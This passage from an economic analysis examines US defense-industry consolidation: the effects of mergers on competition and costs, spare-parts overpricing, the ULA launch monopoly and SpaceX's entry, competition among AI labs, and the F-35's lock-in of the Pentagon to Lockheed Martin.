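The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The 7-point estimate has a margin of error that runs from about 2 to 12 points. A simple comparison of HHI with competition, without the merger arithmetic, gives an effect only an eighth as large. Carril and Duggan attribute the gap to imperfect measures of concentration and to causes running the other way, but that is a wide gap to explain. Carril and Duggan's *Appendix for “The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement”* (2020) also adjusts for the trend each market was following before 1994, which reduces the estimated effect on competition by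 about two-fifths but leaves it clearly above zero.

Carril and Duggan also tested whether firms choose to merge in markets where they already expect the Pentagon to ask for fewer bids, in which case the mergers wouldn't be the cause of the decline in competition. They looked at Lockheed Martin's attempt to buy Northrop Grumman, which the government stopped. If firms were choosing markets this way, competition should still have declined after 1998 in the markets where both companies sold a lot. They found no such decline.

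This is a clever test, but the government had opposed that merger for its own reasons, and the data cover only three years after it. Carril and Duggan therefore also created many hypothetical mergers by pairing large contractors at random. About 4% of these matched the strength of the real merger's result for competition, and about 8% matched its result for contract type, so the finding about competition is firmer.

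Some of the change may have been sensible, because when only one firm is likely to bid, a formal competition achieves little and an official may do better by negotiating directly. But firms with fewer rivals could insist that the Pentagon take the risk of cost overruns. President Barack Obama warned in a 2009 memorandum that contracts awarded without competition and cost-plus contracts both risk wasting public money. On that view, one would expect the mergers to have made weapons more expensive.

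### The missing increase in costs

Carril and Duggan found no sign that the mergers raised spending. In markets where the mergers increased concentration, total spending fell relative to other markets. Their estimate implies a relative drop of about 9% when two firms with 10% of the market each merge, but it is only weakly significant, and it is no longer significant once they allow for earlier trends.

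Spending is a poor guide to price because the records don't show quantities. A $900 million total could be 900 missiles at $1 million each or 600 at $1.5 million. If mergers raised the price and the Pentagon responded by buying fewer missiles, total spending could fall.

The best evidence on costs comes from 194 large weapons programs for which the Pentagon has to send Congress regular cost reports. Merged contractors ran 118 of them and other contractors ran 76. After the mergers, the total cost of the merged contractors' programs rose by 1% to 2% relative to the others, a difference well within the margin of error. After adjusting for changes in quantity, the merged contractors' costs grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, but that could also be chance.

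The study found no clear effect on total cost, but its margin of error runs from about 9% cheaper to 13% more expensive. On a $10 billion program, it could not reliably have distinguished a $1 billion increase from no increase. The method also compares each program before and after the merger, so it depends on programs that were already under way. The Pentagon had chosen many of those contractors while their rivals were still in business, and the mergers may have mattered more for later programs. The comparison also would not detect a price increase that the surviving rivals matched, although Carril and Duggan saw no large increase in either group.

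They think the Pentagon's power as a buyer explains the result, because a contractor that overcharges on one missile risks losing the contract for the next one. The mergers may also have lowered the companies' costs enough to offset higher profit margins, and the data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

It's odd, though, that the Pentagon agreed to bear more of the overruns if it was strong enough to hold down prices. It may have done so because cost-plus contracts let it inspect a company's accounts, which is the next best check on prices when there is no rival bid. Inspection limits what the company can charge on top of its costs but does much less to stop those costs from growing.

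Lower quality could also have hidden a price increase. A contractor with no rivals might charge the same price but do less field testing. Carril and Duggan had no direct measure of quality, but they found that the Pentagon modified and terminated fewer contracts in the more concentrated markets. They take this as a sign that dealing with the merged companies hadn't become more expensive.

Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018), in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies within Industrial Sectors*, studied Pentagon contracts from 2007 to 2016 and also found fewer terminations in concentrated industries. They suggest a less reassuring explanation, that the Pentagon may tolerate a poor supplier because it has nobody to replace it with. Their results on costs depended on how they defined an industry. Contracts in more concentrated industries broke their cost ceilings less often when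 the study used 79 broad industries, but more often when it used 886 narrow ones. These are correlations, with nothing like the merger arithmetic to isolate the cause, so they don't overturn the earlier null result, but they weaken the case for treating few terminations as good news.

US officials have disagreed about whether consolidation raised costs. The Department of Defense conceded in its 2022 competition report that studies had found no strong correlation between consolidation and program prices. Four years later, the White House listed higher costs among the results of consolidation. It cited Carril and Duggan on how often only one company bids, but not their finding on costs, and it didn't estimate the increase. The 2022 statement is closer to the evidence on large programs, though that evidence is too weak to show that the mergers were harmless.

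### Spare parts with only one maker

Auditors have found very high prices in a less conspicuous part of the defense market. TransDigm buys firms that make specialized aircraft parts, often parts that nobody else makes. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) examined 153 TransDigm contracts from 2017 to 2019 and found at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 of the 107 parts reviewed. That was more than half of the $38.3 million the contracts were worth, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*.

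The auditors counted any profit above 15% of cost as excess. In their example, a part costs $70 to make and sells for $1,000, so the profit is $930, or 1,329% of cost. At a 15% profit the part would sell for $80.50, so $919.50 of the price is excess. TransDigm replied, according to BloombergQuint's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits*, that the audit had found no wrongdoing and that businesses normally express profit as a percentage of revenue. By that measure the profit on the example part is 93%, though the Pentagon pays the same $1,000.

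TransDigm could charge so much partly because the Pentagon didn't know what the parts cost to make. The law generally requires a company to certify its costs when it sells without competition, but only on contracts above a threshold, which Congress raised from $750,000 to $2 million in 2018. The Pentagon tends to buy spare parts a few at a time, and more than 95% of TransDigm's contracts fell below the threshold. Contracting officers could still ask for cost figures, but TransDigm could refuse. They asked for figures on 26 of the parts in the audit and received them for two.

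Without cost data, officers usually compared the new price with earlier ones. If TransDigm had already overcharged for a part, the next high price looked normal. Officers couldn't realistically refuse to buy a part that an aircraft needed to fly. In an earlier review, covering 2015 to 2017, the DoD Office of Inspector General quoted at least five officers who said they had needed a part so urgently that they had to accept TransDigm's price. TransDigm later refunded the $16.1 million in excess profit that the review found on 46 parts.

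The lack of a rival made the big price increases possible but doesn't fully explain them, since many of the parts had only one maker before TransDigm took over and asked for more. The DoD Office of Inspector General could compare prices before and after the takeover for 46 parts. Some rose by more than 30% a year between the last purchase from the old owner and the first from TransDigm, while others rose by 5% or less.

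The problem extends beyond TransDigm. Between 1998 and 2015 the inspector general issued 32 reports on spare parts, and only three found that the Pentagon had paid fair prices. Another supplier, Ontic, charged up to 831% more than the Pentagon had previously paid other companies for the same parts. GAO reported in 2018 that officials struggled to judge whether prices were reasonable, partly because they couldn't get data from contractors.

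These audits can't show how common overcharging is, because auditors tend to look where they expect to find it. The House committee that requested the 2021 audit, for example, asked about contracts just below two legal thresholds. Some other reviews were more favorable, including one in 2015 that found mostly fair prices for parts from General Electric. The amounts are also tiny compared with the $420 billion the Pentagon committed to contracts in fiscal 2020.

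The audits are consistent with the null result for large programs because they concern a different kind of purchase. On a new bomber, Pentagon auditors can examine the contractor's costs, Congress receives regular reports, and the contractor hopes to build the next bomber too. On a $40,000 order for latches, nobody has the time or the legal power for that much scrutiny. The Pentagon may be the main buyer and face only one seller in both cases, but it can use its position as main buyer only when it knows enough about costs and is able to wait.

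Pentagon officials asked Congress for a law requiring companies to hand over uncertified cost data when other pricing information wasn't enough. Congress left the requirement out of the defense act for fiscal 2021.

### Fewer influential inventions

Competition also gives companies a reason to invent things. The economists Sabrina Howell, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, with Jason Rathje of the Air Force, measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They compared the six biggest prime contractors of 2019, and every company these had bought since 1976, with other firms working in the same technologies. In 1976 the contractors produced about 15% more innovation than their peers. In 2019 they produced about 15% less, or 40% less excluding the contractors' citations of their own patents, according to the researchers' summary, *How to get Better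 Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, in Microeconomic Insights. The White House, drawing on the same research, puts the relative influence of the contractors' patents at about half its level in 1993, the year of Aspin's dinner.

The mergers may not explain this trend, because the comparison covers more than four decades in which much else changed. Defense research spending shrank relative to the economy, and software companies with no defense business came to lead many technologies. Citations are also an imperfect measure for an industry that keeps some of its best work secret. The trend fits the idea that consolidation weakened innovation, but nobody has isolated the effect of the mergers on patents as Carril and Duggan did for contracts.

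The way the Pentagon asks for inventions also seems to matter. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied an Air Force program that gives small research awards to small companies. In the conventional version, the Air Force specifies what it wants, sometimes as narrowly as a way to measure the health of "high impedance resistive materials." In 2018 it added an open version, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

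The researchers compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later selling its technology to the military by 11 percentage points, an increase of 69% over the average. Winning a conventional award had no such effect and mainly helped the company win more awards of the same kind. The difference also appeared among 507 companies that had applied for both kinds of award, so it didn't come only from open awards attracting better applicants.

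This suggests that the Pentagon could have five times as many bidders and still learn little if it asked them all for the same narrowly defined product. But the awards were small and went to small companies, so the result may not apply to contracts for bombers or submarines.

The large contractors may also have had less reason to spend on new ideas and factories. The White House reports that between the 2000s and the 2010s defense companies began to spend more on dividends and share buybacks than on research and production capacity. Most of the change came from larger payments to shareholders, as investment fell only from 6.2% to 5.9% of revenue.

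### Capacity to build missiles

The 2022 report from the Department of Defense expresses more concern about production than about prices. It counts seven prime contractors for missiles and munitions, down from 30 three decades earlier. Three companies supply 90% of the missiles. Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, have a single prime contractor, and larger companies are trying to buy the specialized firms that supply it. New companies would have to buy large sites and blast-resistant buildings before they could handle explosives.

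Even a program worth tens of billions of dollars can end up with one bidder. In 2019 Boeing withdrew from the competition to build the Air Force's new intercontinental missile, complaining that the terms didn't allow fair competition, and Northrop Grumman received the contract as the only bidder. Northrop Grumman had bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018.

A count of companies doesn't measure capacity, though, since three companies with large, steady orders could build more missiles than thirteen with small ones. The Pentagon's buying habits have contributed to the shortage. The armed services often hold missile orders flat or postpone them when budgets are tight, and suppliers leave. Makers of castings and forgings, the shaped metal parts inside almost every weapon, also get small and irregular orders. The hold-up problem worsens the shortage, because a company that can't rely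 on future orders or prices has little reason to build a second production line.

The White House reports that American defense and space production has grown only modestly since 1991, while total industrial production has grown by 60%. Fewer orders explain some of that, but the mix of contractors has also changed. Before 1993, about two-thirds of spending on major weapons went to companies that also had substantial civilian businesses, and about 5% went to pure defense specialists. The specialists' share is now 60%. In an emergency, companies with civilian factories could in principle move workers and machines to military production, while a specialist has to build extra capacity or already have it idle.

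The mergers of the 1990s were meant to remove idle capacity. Closing a plant counted as a saving then, although a planner preparing for a long war would see it as a loss. The companies could have cut the Pentagon's overhead costs in 1997 and still left it short of missiles 25 years later. Carril and Duggan's study couldn't detect this loss of capacity because it measured what the Pentagon paid for the weapons it ordered, not how many more it could have ordered in a crisis.

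The Pentagon has the opposite problem with batteries. It depends on a few suppliers and on materials processed mostly in China, but it buys too small a share of the world's batteries to have much influence over the companies that make them. Its position with the AI labs is closer to this than to its position with bomber makers.

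## Joint ventures between rivals and the entry of new suppliers

Defense companies can stop competing with each other without merging. They can bid together for a contract, or move one line of business into a company they own jointly. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in this way in 2006, which left the Pentagon with only one company to launch its larger satellites. It took about ten years for a new supplier, SpaceX, to restore competition.

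### Teaming agreements

Few companies can build a whole warship or satellite alone, so contractors form teams before they bid. A prime contractor might agree to buy its sonar from a partner if it wins, and the partner helps prepare the bid. Many of these teaming agreements are exclusive, meaning the partner promises not to join another team for the same contract. Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (1999) explains that exclusivity reassures the prime, while the partner risks having joined a losing team.

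Suppose three shipyards want to build a destroyer and only one company makes a suitable sonar. If that company signs an exclusive agreement with one yard, the other two can't offer a complete ship. The Pentagon then gets only one usable bid, even though the shipyards haven't merged and the antitrust agencies have no merger to review.

In the late 1990s, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said, "We look with some anxiety at the informal teaming arrangements," according to Aviation Week's *Teaming agreements come under Pentagon scrutiny*. In January 1999 Gansler, the head of acquisition, told contracting officers to examine exclusive teams, including those based on unwritten understandings. According to FindLaw's *Exclusive Teaming Agreements and Competitor Collaborations*, officers could order a team to dissolve, require a company with a unique product to offer it to every bidder on fair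 terms, or demand a say in the choice of subcontractors. Pentagon auditors were to treat exclusivity as anticompetitive only when a team member was the sole provider of something essential.

Washington Technology reported that some people in the industry took the memo as a quiet criticism of the recent mergers. The two problems were connected, because an exclusive agreement does the most harm when no other company can replace the partner, and mergers had left fewer replacements. GAO noted in 1998 that, in some merger settlements, the government had already barred the merged company from enforcing its exclusive agreements.

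The Pentagon proposed a formal rule on exclusive teaming in November 1999 but withdrew it in April 2002, saying nobody had shown a need for it. The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys spy satellites, disagreed and banned exclusive teaming on its own contracts in 2004, according to Crowell & Moring's *NRO Prohibits Exclusive Teaming Agreements* (2004). It's hard to say who was right, because the records show little about bids that companies never made.

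The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 (Mondaq). Rival AI labs that wanted to cooperate, for instance to slow development as their leaders have jointly called for, would therefore have little official guidance on what the law allows.

### Two rockets and too few launches

In 1994 the Air Force began a program to replace its older rockets and cut launch costs by 25%. It first planned to choose a single supplier but later kept two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, because it expected enough commercial satellite launches to keep both busy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads*, the commercial market never grew as expected, and both companies considered leaving the business.

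The Pentagon couldn't easily do without either company. Five American launches had failed within a year in the late 1990s, destroying three national security satellites at a cost of more than $3 billion. In 2004 the George W. Bush administration required the Pentagon to maintain two families of rockets, so that one could fly if a fault grounded the other. The government began paying much of both companies' fixed costs.

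In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced that they would put their rockets into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The companies were suing each other at the time. Lockheed Martin had accused Boeing of racketeering and of monopolizing government launches, and the agreement required both companies to seek a halt to the lawsuit. ULA would keep Boeing's Delta and Lockheed Martin's Atlas rockets but build and launch them with a single workforce.

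The companies promised to save the government $100 million to $150 million a year. Their better argument was that two workforces splitting so few launches each got too little experience to stay proficient, and that a single team handling every launch should make fewer mistakes.

### Why the FTC allowed a monopoly

The FTC's staff didn't accept that the savings could justify the deal. Moiseyev (2006), in *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, warned the Pentagon of "a durable monopoly." Developing a rocket took many years and more than $1 billion. A government satellite also cost about $1 billion and took five years to build, so officials wouldn't risk one on an unproven rocket. SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002, had not yet reached orbit.

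There may have been little competition left to lose, since the Pentagon already planned to divide its launches between the two companies without bidding and to pay them nearly $550 million a year toward their infrastructure. Moiseyev countered that the Pentagon could still reward the better performer with extra launches, and that the arrangement was due to end in 2011.

In a letter to the FTC, the Pentagon acknowledged that, on the most negative view, ULA would almost certainly lead to higher prices and less innovation, and it agreed that the savings were too small to justify the loss of competition. It still supported the venture because it expected fewer failed launches.

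The FTC's five commissioners approved ULA unanimously in October 2006. William Kovacic, who was one of them, explains in *Competition Policy Retrospective* (2020) that they saw little chance of persuading a judge to overrule the Pentagon on national security. Even if they had won in court, the Pentagon could have held one last competition and then bought only from the winner.

The FTC imposed three conditions to address side effects of the monopoly. ULA had to cooperate equally with all makers of government satellites, because its owners made satellites too. The owners' satellite businesses had to consider other launch companies fairly, and ULA and both owners had to protect rivals' confidential information.

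SpaceX had sued in October 2005 to block the venture, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) asked the FTC to stop the venture or at least impose stricter terms. SpaceX wanted ULA to refund the Air Force for subsidized costs whenever ULA sold launches to other customers, and it wanted the government to cancel the launches reserved for ULA through 2011. The FTC's three conditions included neither measure, and the commissioners relied instead on spoken assurances from the Pentagon and NASA that both agencies would help new companies qualify.

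### What the monopoly delivered

By July 2020 ULA had completed 140 launches without a failure. Kovacic, who voted for the deal and so isn't neutral, calls this a striking achievement but says nobody can know whether two separate companies would have done as well. There are reasons to doubt that the merger was responsible. ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, said the Atlas and Delta staffs "didn't really mix all that much." The Congressional Research Service links the improvement to closer government oversight after the failures of the 1990s. The Atlas V's Russian engine began its unbroken run of successes in 2000, six years before ULA existed.

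The record on cost is worse, though less clear than critics suggest. From 2006, the Air Force bought launches from ULA without competition, under contracts that didn't separate the cost of a launch from other costs. GAO (2014) concluded that the Pentagon may not have known enough to negotiate fair prices. The officers who bought TransDigm's spare parts had a similar problem.

Between 2012 and 2013, the estimated cost of the whole program doubled from $35 billion to $69.6 billion, but the new estimate covered ten more years and 150 rockets instead of 91. The cost per rocket rose by about a fifth, from about $385 million to $464 million. This increase doesn't measure how much the monopoly cost, because it had several causes, including unstable demand, and because the $385 million was also a price set without competition.

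### How SpaceX got in

SpaceX first reached orbit in September 2008. Musk had put in about $100 million of his own money, but the company also needed a customer willing to take a chance on it. The Air Force wanted suppliers with a record of success, which a new company couldn't build without launches. But NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and it tolerated occasional failures. Kovacic considers NASA pivotal to SpaceX's rise, although the agency had neither supported nor opposed ULA.

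In December 2013 the Air Force committed to buying 35 more rocket cores from ULA. It soon cut the number of other launches open to competition from 14 to 7. At a Senate hearing, Musk said that the government had to budget more than $380 million per ULA launch, on top of more than $1 billion a year for the company's fixed costs. He said SpaceX could supply a rocket for about $90 million, according to CBS News' *Musk argues for competition in military launch contracts*. The comparison overstated SpaceX's advantage, because its rockets couldn't yet lift the heaviest satellites.

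SpaceX sued the Air Force on April 28, 2014 over its sole-source purchase from ULA. A general defended the purchase as a "good deal" for taxpayers (Aviation Week, *Amid SpaceX Protest, USAF Defends Sole-Source EELV Strategy*), and ULA (2014) replied that it was the only certified company that met all the military's requirements. Kovacic thinks the lawsuit led the Air Force to open more launches to bidding. On May 26, 2015, the Air Force announced that SpaceX's Falcon 9 could carry national security satellites (Cowing 2015, *USAF Gives SpaceX Certification*).

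A month later, ULA itself warned Congress about monopoly. Congress had restricted the use of the Atlas V's Russian engine after Russia's intervention in Ukraine. ULA's chief executive argued, in testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015), that the law would make SpaceX the only company able to launch many critical satellites.

SpaceX won its first Air Force contract, to launch a navigation satellite, for $83 million. That was about 40% less than ULA had charged, and it is better evidence than either company's claims because the Air Force agreed to pay it. By 2017 ULA had cut the price of its Atlas V by about a third. In the wider market, the price of heavy launches to low orbit fell from $11,600 per kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018, according to a study cited in GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025). Rivalry can't explain all of that drop, since SpaceX had also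 learned to land and reuse its rockets.

In August 2020 the military split its next launch orders almost evenly, with $337 million for ULA and $316 million for SpaceX. SpaceX has since moved ahead. When the Space Force divided up its most demanding launches in April 2025, it planned to give SpaceX 28, ULA 19 and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin 7. Unlike its rivals, SpaceX also launches for its own satellite internet service, Starlink, which GAO reports has accounted for most American commercial launches since 2023. The Pentagon has more choice than it had in 2006, but it now relies most on SpaceX, the company that ended ULA's monopoly.

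Moiseyev's prediction held for the next two years, the period merger reviewers normally consider, but failed within ten. To enter the market, SpaceX needed a wealthy founder, a second government agency ready to buy, and a lawsuit. It still waited about eight years after reaching orbit to win a military launch in open competition.

### Palantir, Anduril and the next primes

SpaceX was the first of a group of newer military suppliers backed by private investors. Palantir sells data-analysis software, including the Maven system that the Pentagon uses to combine military intelligence. Anduril, founded in 2017, makes drones and other autonomous weapons. Palantir and Anduril present themselves as challengers to the established prime contractors, and people in the industry disagree about whether they are repeating the mergers of the 1990s.

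Hooper (2025), in *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants*, argues that the new defense suppliers are consolidating. Hooper, who works for a firm that advises small defense companies, notes that Anduril bought three smaller companies and the drone maker Shield AI bought two. He admits that these deals were tiny by the standards of the 1990s, but he worries more about what comes next. The military wants its ships, aircraft and satellites to work as one system, and the company that connects them may become the only one able to extend it. The Pentagon would then have to buy from that company without competition.

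Dustin Walker, an Anduril executive, replied a month later in *Giants and the Myth of America's New Defense Consolidation* (Walker, 2025). He notes that Anduril's three acquisitions brought in 151 employees. All the newer technology companies together received less than 1% of defense contract awards, while the top five primes received more than 33%. Walker's best example is Blue Force Technologies, an aircraft company with 81 employees. After buying it, Anduril won a place over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in the Air Force's program for drones that fly alongside fighters.

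Walker has the better case on the acquisitions. Anduril was using them to enter new markets, and such deals barely raise concentration by Carril and Duggan's measure. A company with 81 employees was also unlikely to win that contract alone.

But a count of acquisitions is little help in assessing Hooper's main worry, because a supplier can also become hard to replace when its product is good and the customer has built everything around it. SpaceX came to lead the launch market without buying its rivals, and Hooper names no acquisition by Palantir. Walker responds that the Pentagon increasingly demands open technical standards so that it can plug in another company's software or hardware. That would help if officials enforce the demand, which is hard to do once a system is in daily use.

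### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. A railway between two towns is the usual example, because a second track would cost as much as the first and might carry nothing the first couldn't.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects two arguments that AI is a natural monopoly. The first is that training a leading model is expensive, while answering one more question with it costs little. The second is that a popular model collects more data from its users, which could help its developer improve it and attract still more users.

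They first reply that training costs are small compared with the market. OpenAI spent about $100 million training GPT-4 and by some estimates $1 billion on GPT-5, but it expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They also think that user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve their models largely by giving them problems in virtual environments where software can check the answers, and a company doesn't need millions of users to build these environments.

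Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that competitors can imitate the leading AI company. A model's performance rises slowly with the computing power used to train it, so a company that spends far less can still get fairly close to the leader. Training methods also keep improving. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a model much better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. They acknowledge that this figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model, but note that others could then repeat the method without paying for that research again. They also point out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

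Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, expects the industry to become less competitive. His analysis covers not only AI models but also the computing power, data and distribution that a new developer needs. Large technology companies control much of these resources and can favor their own products or partners. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so both accounts could be correct. A new lab may easily copy a rival's methods but still depend on that rival's investors for its data centers.

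### Catching up and leading

The cost of using AI of a given quality is falling very fast. Goldstein and Salib give the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a user fed into it. GPT-5, its more capable successor, cost $1.25 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. These are prices for using a model, but a new developer has to train one first.

Goldstein and Salib also cite two 2024 estimates of training costs from the research group Epoch AI. The cost of training a model of fixed ability was halving about every eight months, while the cost of the largest training runs was doubling in the same time. If both rates held after a leader had spent $1 billion on a model, the costs would develop like this:

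| Months later | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of training a new leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 8 | $500 million | $2 billion |
| 16 | $250 million | $4 billion |
| 24 | $125 million | $8 billion |

After two years, a newcomer could match the old model for an eighth of its original cost but would need 64 times that amount to take the lead. The rates have probably changed since 2024, but the example shows how entering the AI market can get easier while leading it gets harder.

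Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the main way for others to catch up. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these models trail the leading ones by about six months. Companies that have released them include Meta and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

How much this helps the Pentagon depends on the job. A model several months old may be good enough for summarizing reports, and a lab that overcharged for that work would soon lose it. But those months could matter for finding flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy does, and only a few labs could compete for that job. Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to trust one on a classified network.

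Even so, entry could be quicker for AI than it was for rockets. SpaceX had to design, build and prove its own rocket before the military would use it. A contractor that already has cleared staff and secure computers could run an American open-weight model for the Pentagon without training its own. It would still need official approval for classified work, much as SpaceX needed certification.

### SpaceX buys an AI lab

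In February 2026 SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's main launch contractors, announced that it had acquired xAI, a frontier AI lab that Musk also controlled. Musk said the aim was to build data centers in orbit.

The deal left the number of competing AI labs unchanged. The risk is closer to the one the FTC saw in 2006, when it required ULA to deal fairly with its owners' satellite competitors. If data centers in orbit prove practical, other AI labs may have to buy launches from a competitor. The Pentagon could also be negotiating with the same company over rockets and AI models, which would make a dispute over one more likely to affect the other.

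## How the Pentagon and its suppliers came to depend on each other

The Pentagon buys rocket launches in batches, so it could give some to SpaceX once SpaceX was ready. But when it buys a fighter aircraft, it chooses one design and then needs the maker for spare parts, repairs and upgrades for as long as the aircraft flies. The Pentagon is then locked in, meaning it can't change supplier without large cost or delay. The maker also depends on the Pentagon, because its only other customers are foreign governments that the US government approves.

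### How the F-35 tied the Pentagon to Lockheed Martin

In 2001 Lockheed Martin beat Boeing in the competition to build the F-35, a stealth fighter. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps would each replace older aircraft, including the F-16 and the Harrier, with a version of it. Winning this one competition therefore made Lockheed the supplier of most of the country's new fighters.

The Pentagon operates more than 800 F-35s and plans to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). It expects the program to last until 2088, and operating and supporting the American fleet until then should cost $1.6 trillion, or about $640 million per aircraft. Lockheed Martin will receive only part of this, since the figure includes the pay of pilots and mechanics. But the Pentagon relies heavily on Lockheed Martin to support the airframe and Pratt & Whitney to support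 the engine.

The Pentagon could rely less on its suppliers if it had the technical data for its weapons. For a fighter, this includes drawings, repair manuals and software. The Pentagon needs both the data and the legal right to use it before it can do a repair itself or hire another company. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) compares the problem to attempting a major car repair without a manual.

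The price of an aircraft's repair data depends on when the Pentagon asks for it. Suppose a full set would save $3 billion over the aircraft's life, because other companies could then bid for the repairs. While two manufacturers are still competing to build the aircraft, neither can ask for anything near $3 billion without risking the contract. Once the Pentagon has picked a winner, that company can ask for almost the full $3 billion. An official who wants to keep the initial price down still has a reason to leave the data for later, even though it will cost more then.

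GAO warned about this in 2014 and recommended that the Pentagon list the F-35 data it owned, the data it needed and what that would cost. The Pentagon agreed but still hasn't fully done so. In 2023 officials said that many projects to improve the military's own maintenance had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers dragged on. In 2025 mechanics were finding serious corrosion that they couldn't repair without a contractor's help. The Pentagon has begun planning to rely less on contractors, and GAO reports that by March 2026 it had set up teams to work on transferring parts of the F-35's support.

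Alternatives also disappear after the Pentagon chooses a supplier. A losing bidder moves its engineers to other work, and the production lines for older aircraft eventually close. The Pentagon paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop a second engine for the F-35 but canceled it in 2011 to save money. All 123 F-35 engines that Pratt & Whitney delivered in 2024 were late, and the Pentagon had nowhere else to buy them. Some smaller parts are scarce for similar reasons. In a 2025 study, Lockheed Martin identified 48 parts whose suppliers couldn't meet demand, and shortages of some of them, such as the cockpit canopy, often ground aircraft.

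The government once had an alternative to private suppliers. Before the Second World War, Mullins writes, the Army and Navy designed and made most of their weapons in government laboratories, arsenals and shipyards. Private yards increased their share of naval construction and repair from 55% to 85% between 1953 and 1960, and in 1967 Congress required the Navy to build all its new ships in them. During the 1970s, when private builders weren't bidding for some naval ships, at least one admiral suggested that the Navy go back to building its own, but it had already closed some of its yards.

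### Too few people to judge the bids

To negotiate with a sole supplier, the Pentagon needs staff who can read a contractor's accounts and recognize when its cost estimates are too optimistic. It cut its acquisition workforce by half between 1989 and 1999. From 2001 to 2015 the workforce grew by 21%, but the value of the Pentagon's contracts grew by 43%.

Mullins describes a small case at Fort Eustis, an Army base in Virginia. In 1982 Northrop won a contract to run the base's food, laundry, transport and maintenance by bidding $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees. The contract was cost-plus, and Northrop cost $600,000 more than the employees would have. By the time the contract came up for renewal, the base had lost the staff who used to do the work, so it couldn't offer to take the work back.

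The F-35 program has a bigger version of the same weakness. The Pentagon owns the spare parts until mechanics install them, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no record of how many it had bought or where they all were. Contractors held much of the inventory, and their procedures let their employees transfer government-owned parts. Between 2020 and 2023 the Pentagon also paid contractors incentive fees for readiness, although the targets didn't match what the services required and the fleet kept missing its goals.

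In fiscal 2021, the average F-35 could carry out at least one of its missions 67% of the time. By 2025 this had fallen to 44%, and it could carry out all of them only 25% of the time. Lock-in is only part of the reason. The program office blames the services for buying aircraft before spare parts and repair shops, and some new aircraft couldn't yet carry out any of their missions because their software was late. But a customer with an alternative might have stopped buying, whereas the Pentagon is still adding aircraft and is seeking $13.7 billion more for support through 2031 than it had planned to spend.

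### Lockheed Martin's need for the Pentagon

In the early Cold War, many arms makers could have survived without Pentagon contracts. Ford, General Motors and General Electric ran defense divisions alongside much larger civilian businesses. That changed in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan's military buildup coincided with a slump in civilian orders. The military share of American aircraft production rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985, Mullins reports, and by then 93% of the work in shipyards was military.

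Lockheed Martin made 73% of its 2024 sales to the US government and almost all of the rest to foreign customers, according to its annual report. (The 92.5% that Dubach gives for government contracts probably includes many of the foreign sales.) The F-35 alone accounted for about a quarter of the company's sales. Lockheed Martin would suffer badly if the Pentagon gave up on the aircraft, so it has as much reason as the Pentagon to preserve the relationship.

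Moving into civilian business is hard for defense contractors. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, explains that aerospace engineers had learned to build to a precision that civilian customers rarely needed and wouldn't pay for. The companies' salespeople knew how to deal with government agencies but had little idea how to sell to businesses. General Dynamics, for example, developed an advanced piece of office equipment called Datagraphix but handled its sales badly.

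Lockheed came close to failing in 1971. It held most of the Pentagon's "total package" contracts, which fixed the price of developing and building an aircraft before anyone knew what either would cost. Two aircraft developed under these contracts, the C-5A transport and the Cheyenne helicopter, had technical problems that the company never overcame. Its shipbuilding business was also in trouble. Then Rolls-Royce, which was developing the engine for Lockheed's new L-1011 airliner, went bankrupt.

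In August 1971 Congress agreed to guarantee $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed, which meant the government would pay the banks only if Lockheed didn't. The bill passed the Senate by a single vote. Lockheed repaid the loans, so the rescue cost the Treasury nothing.

The loans were meant to save a civilian airliner, but the Pentagon depended on the company for transport planes and the Navy's submarine missiles. A large contractor's problems can thus become the government's even when they begin outside defense. But a one-vote margin is poor evidence that the government would always step in.

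### Does the government always keep big contractors alive?

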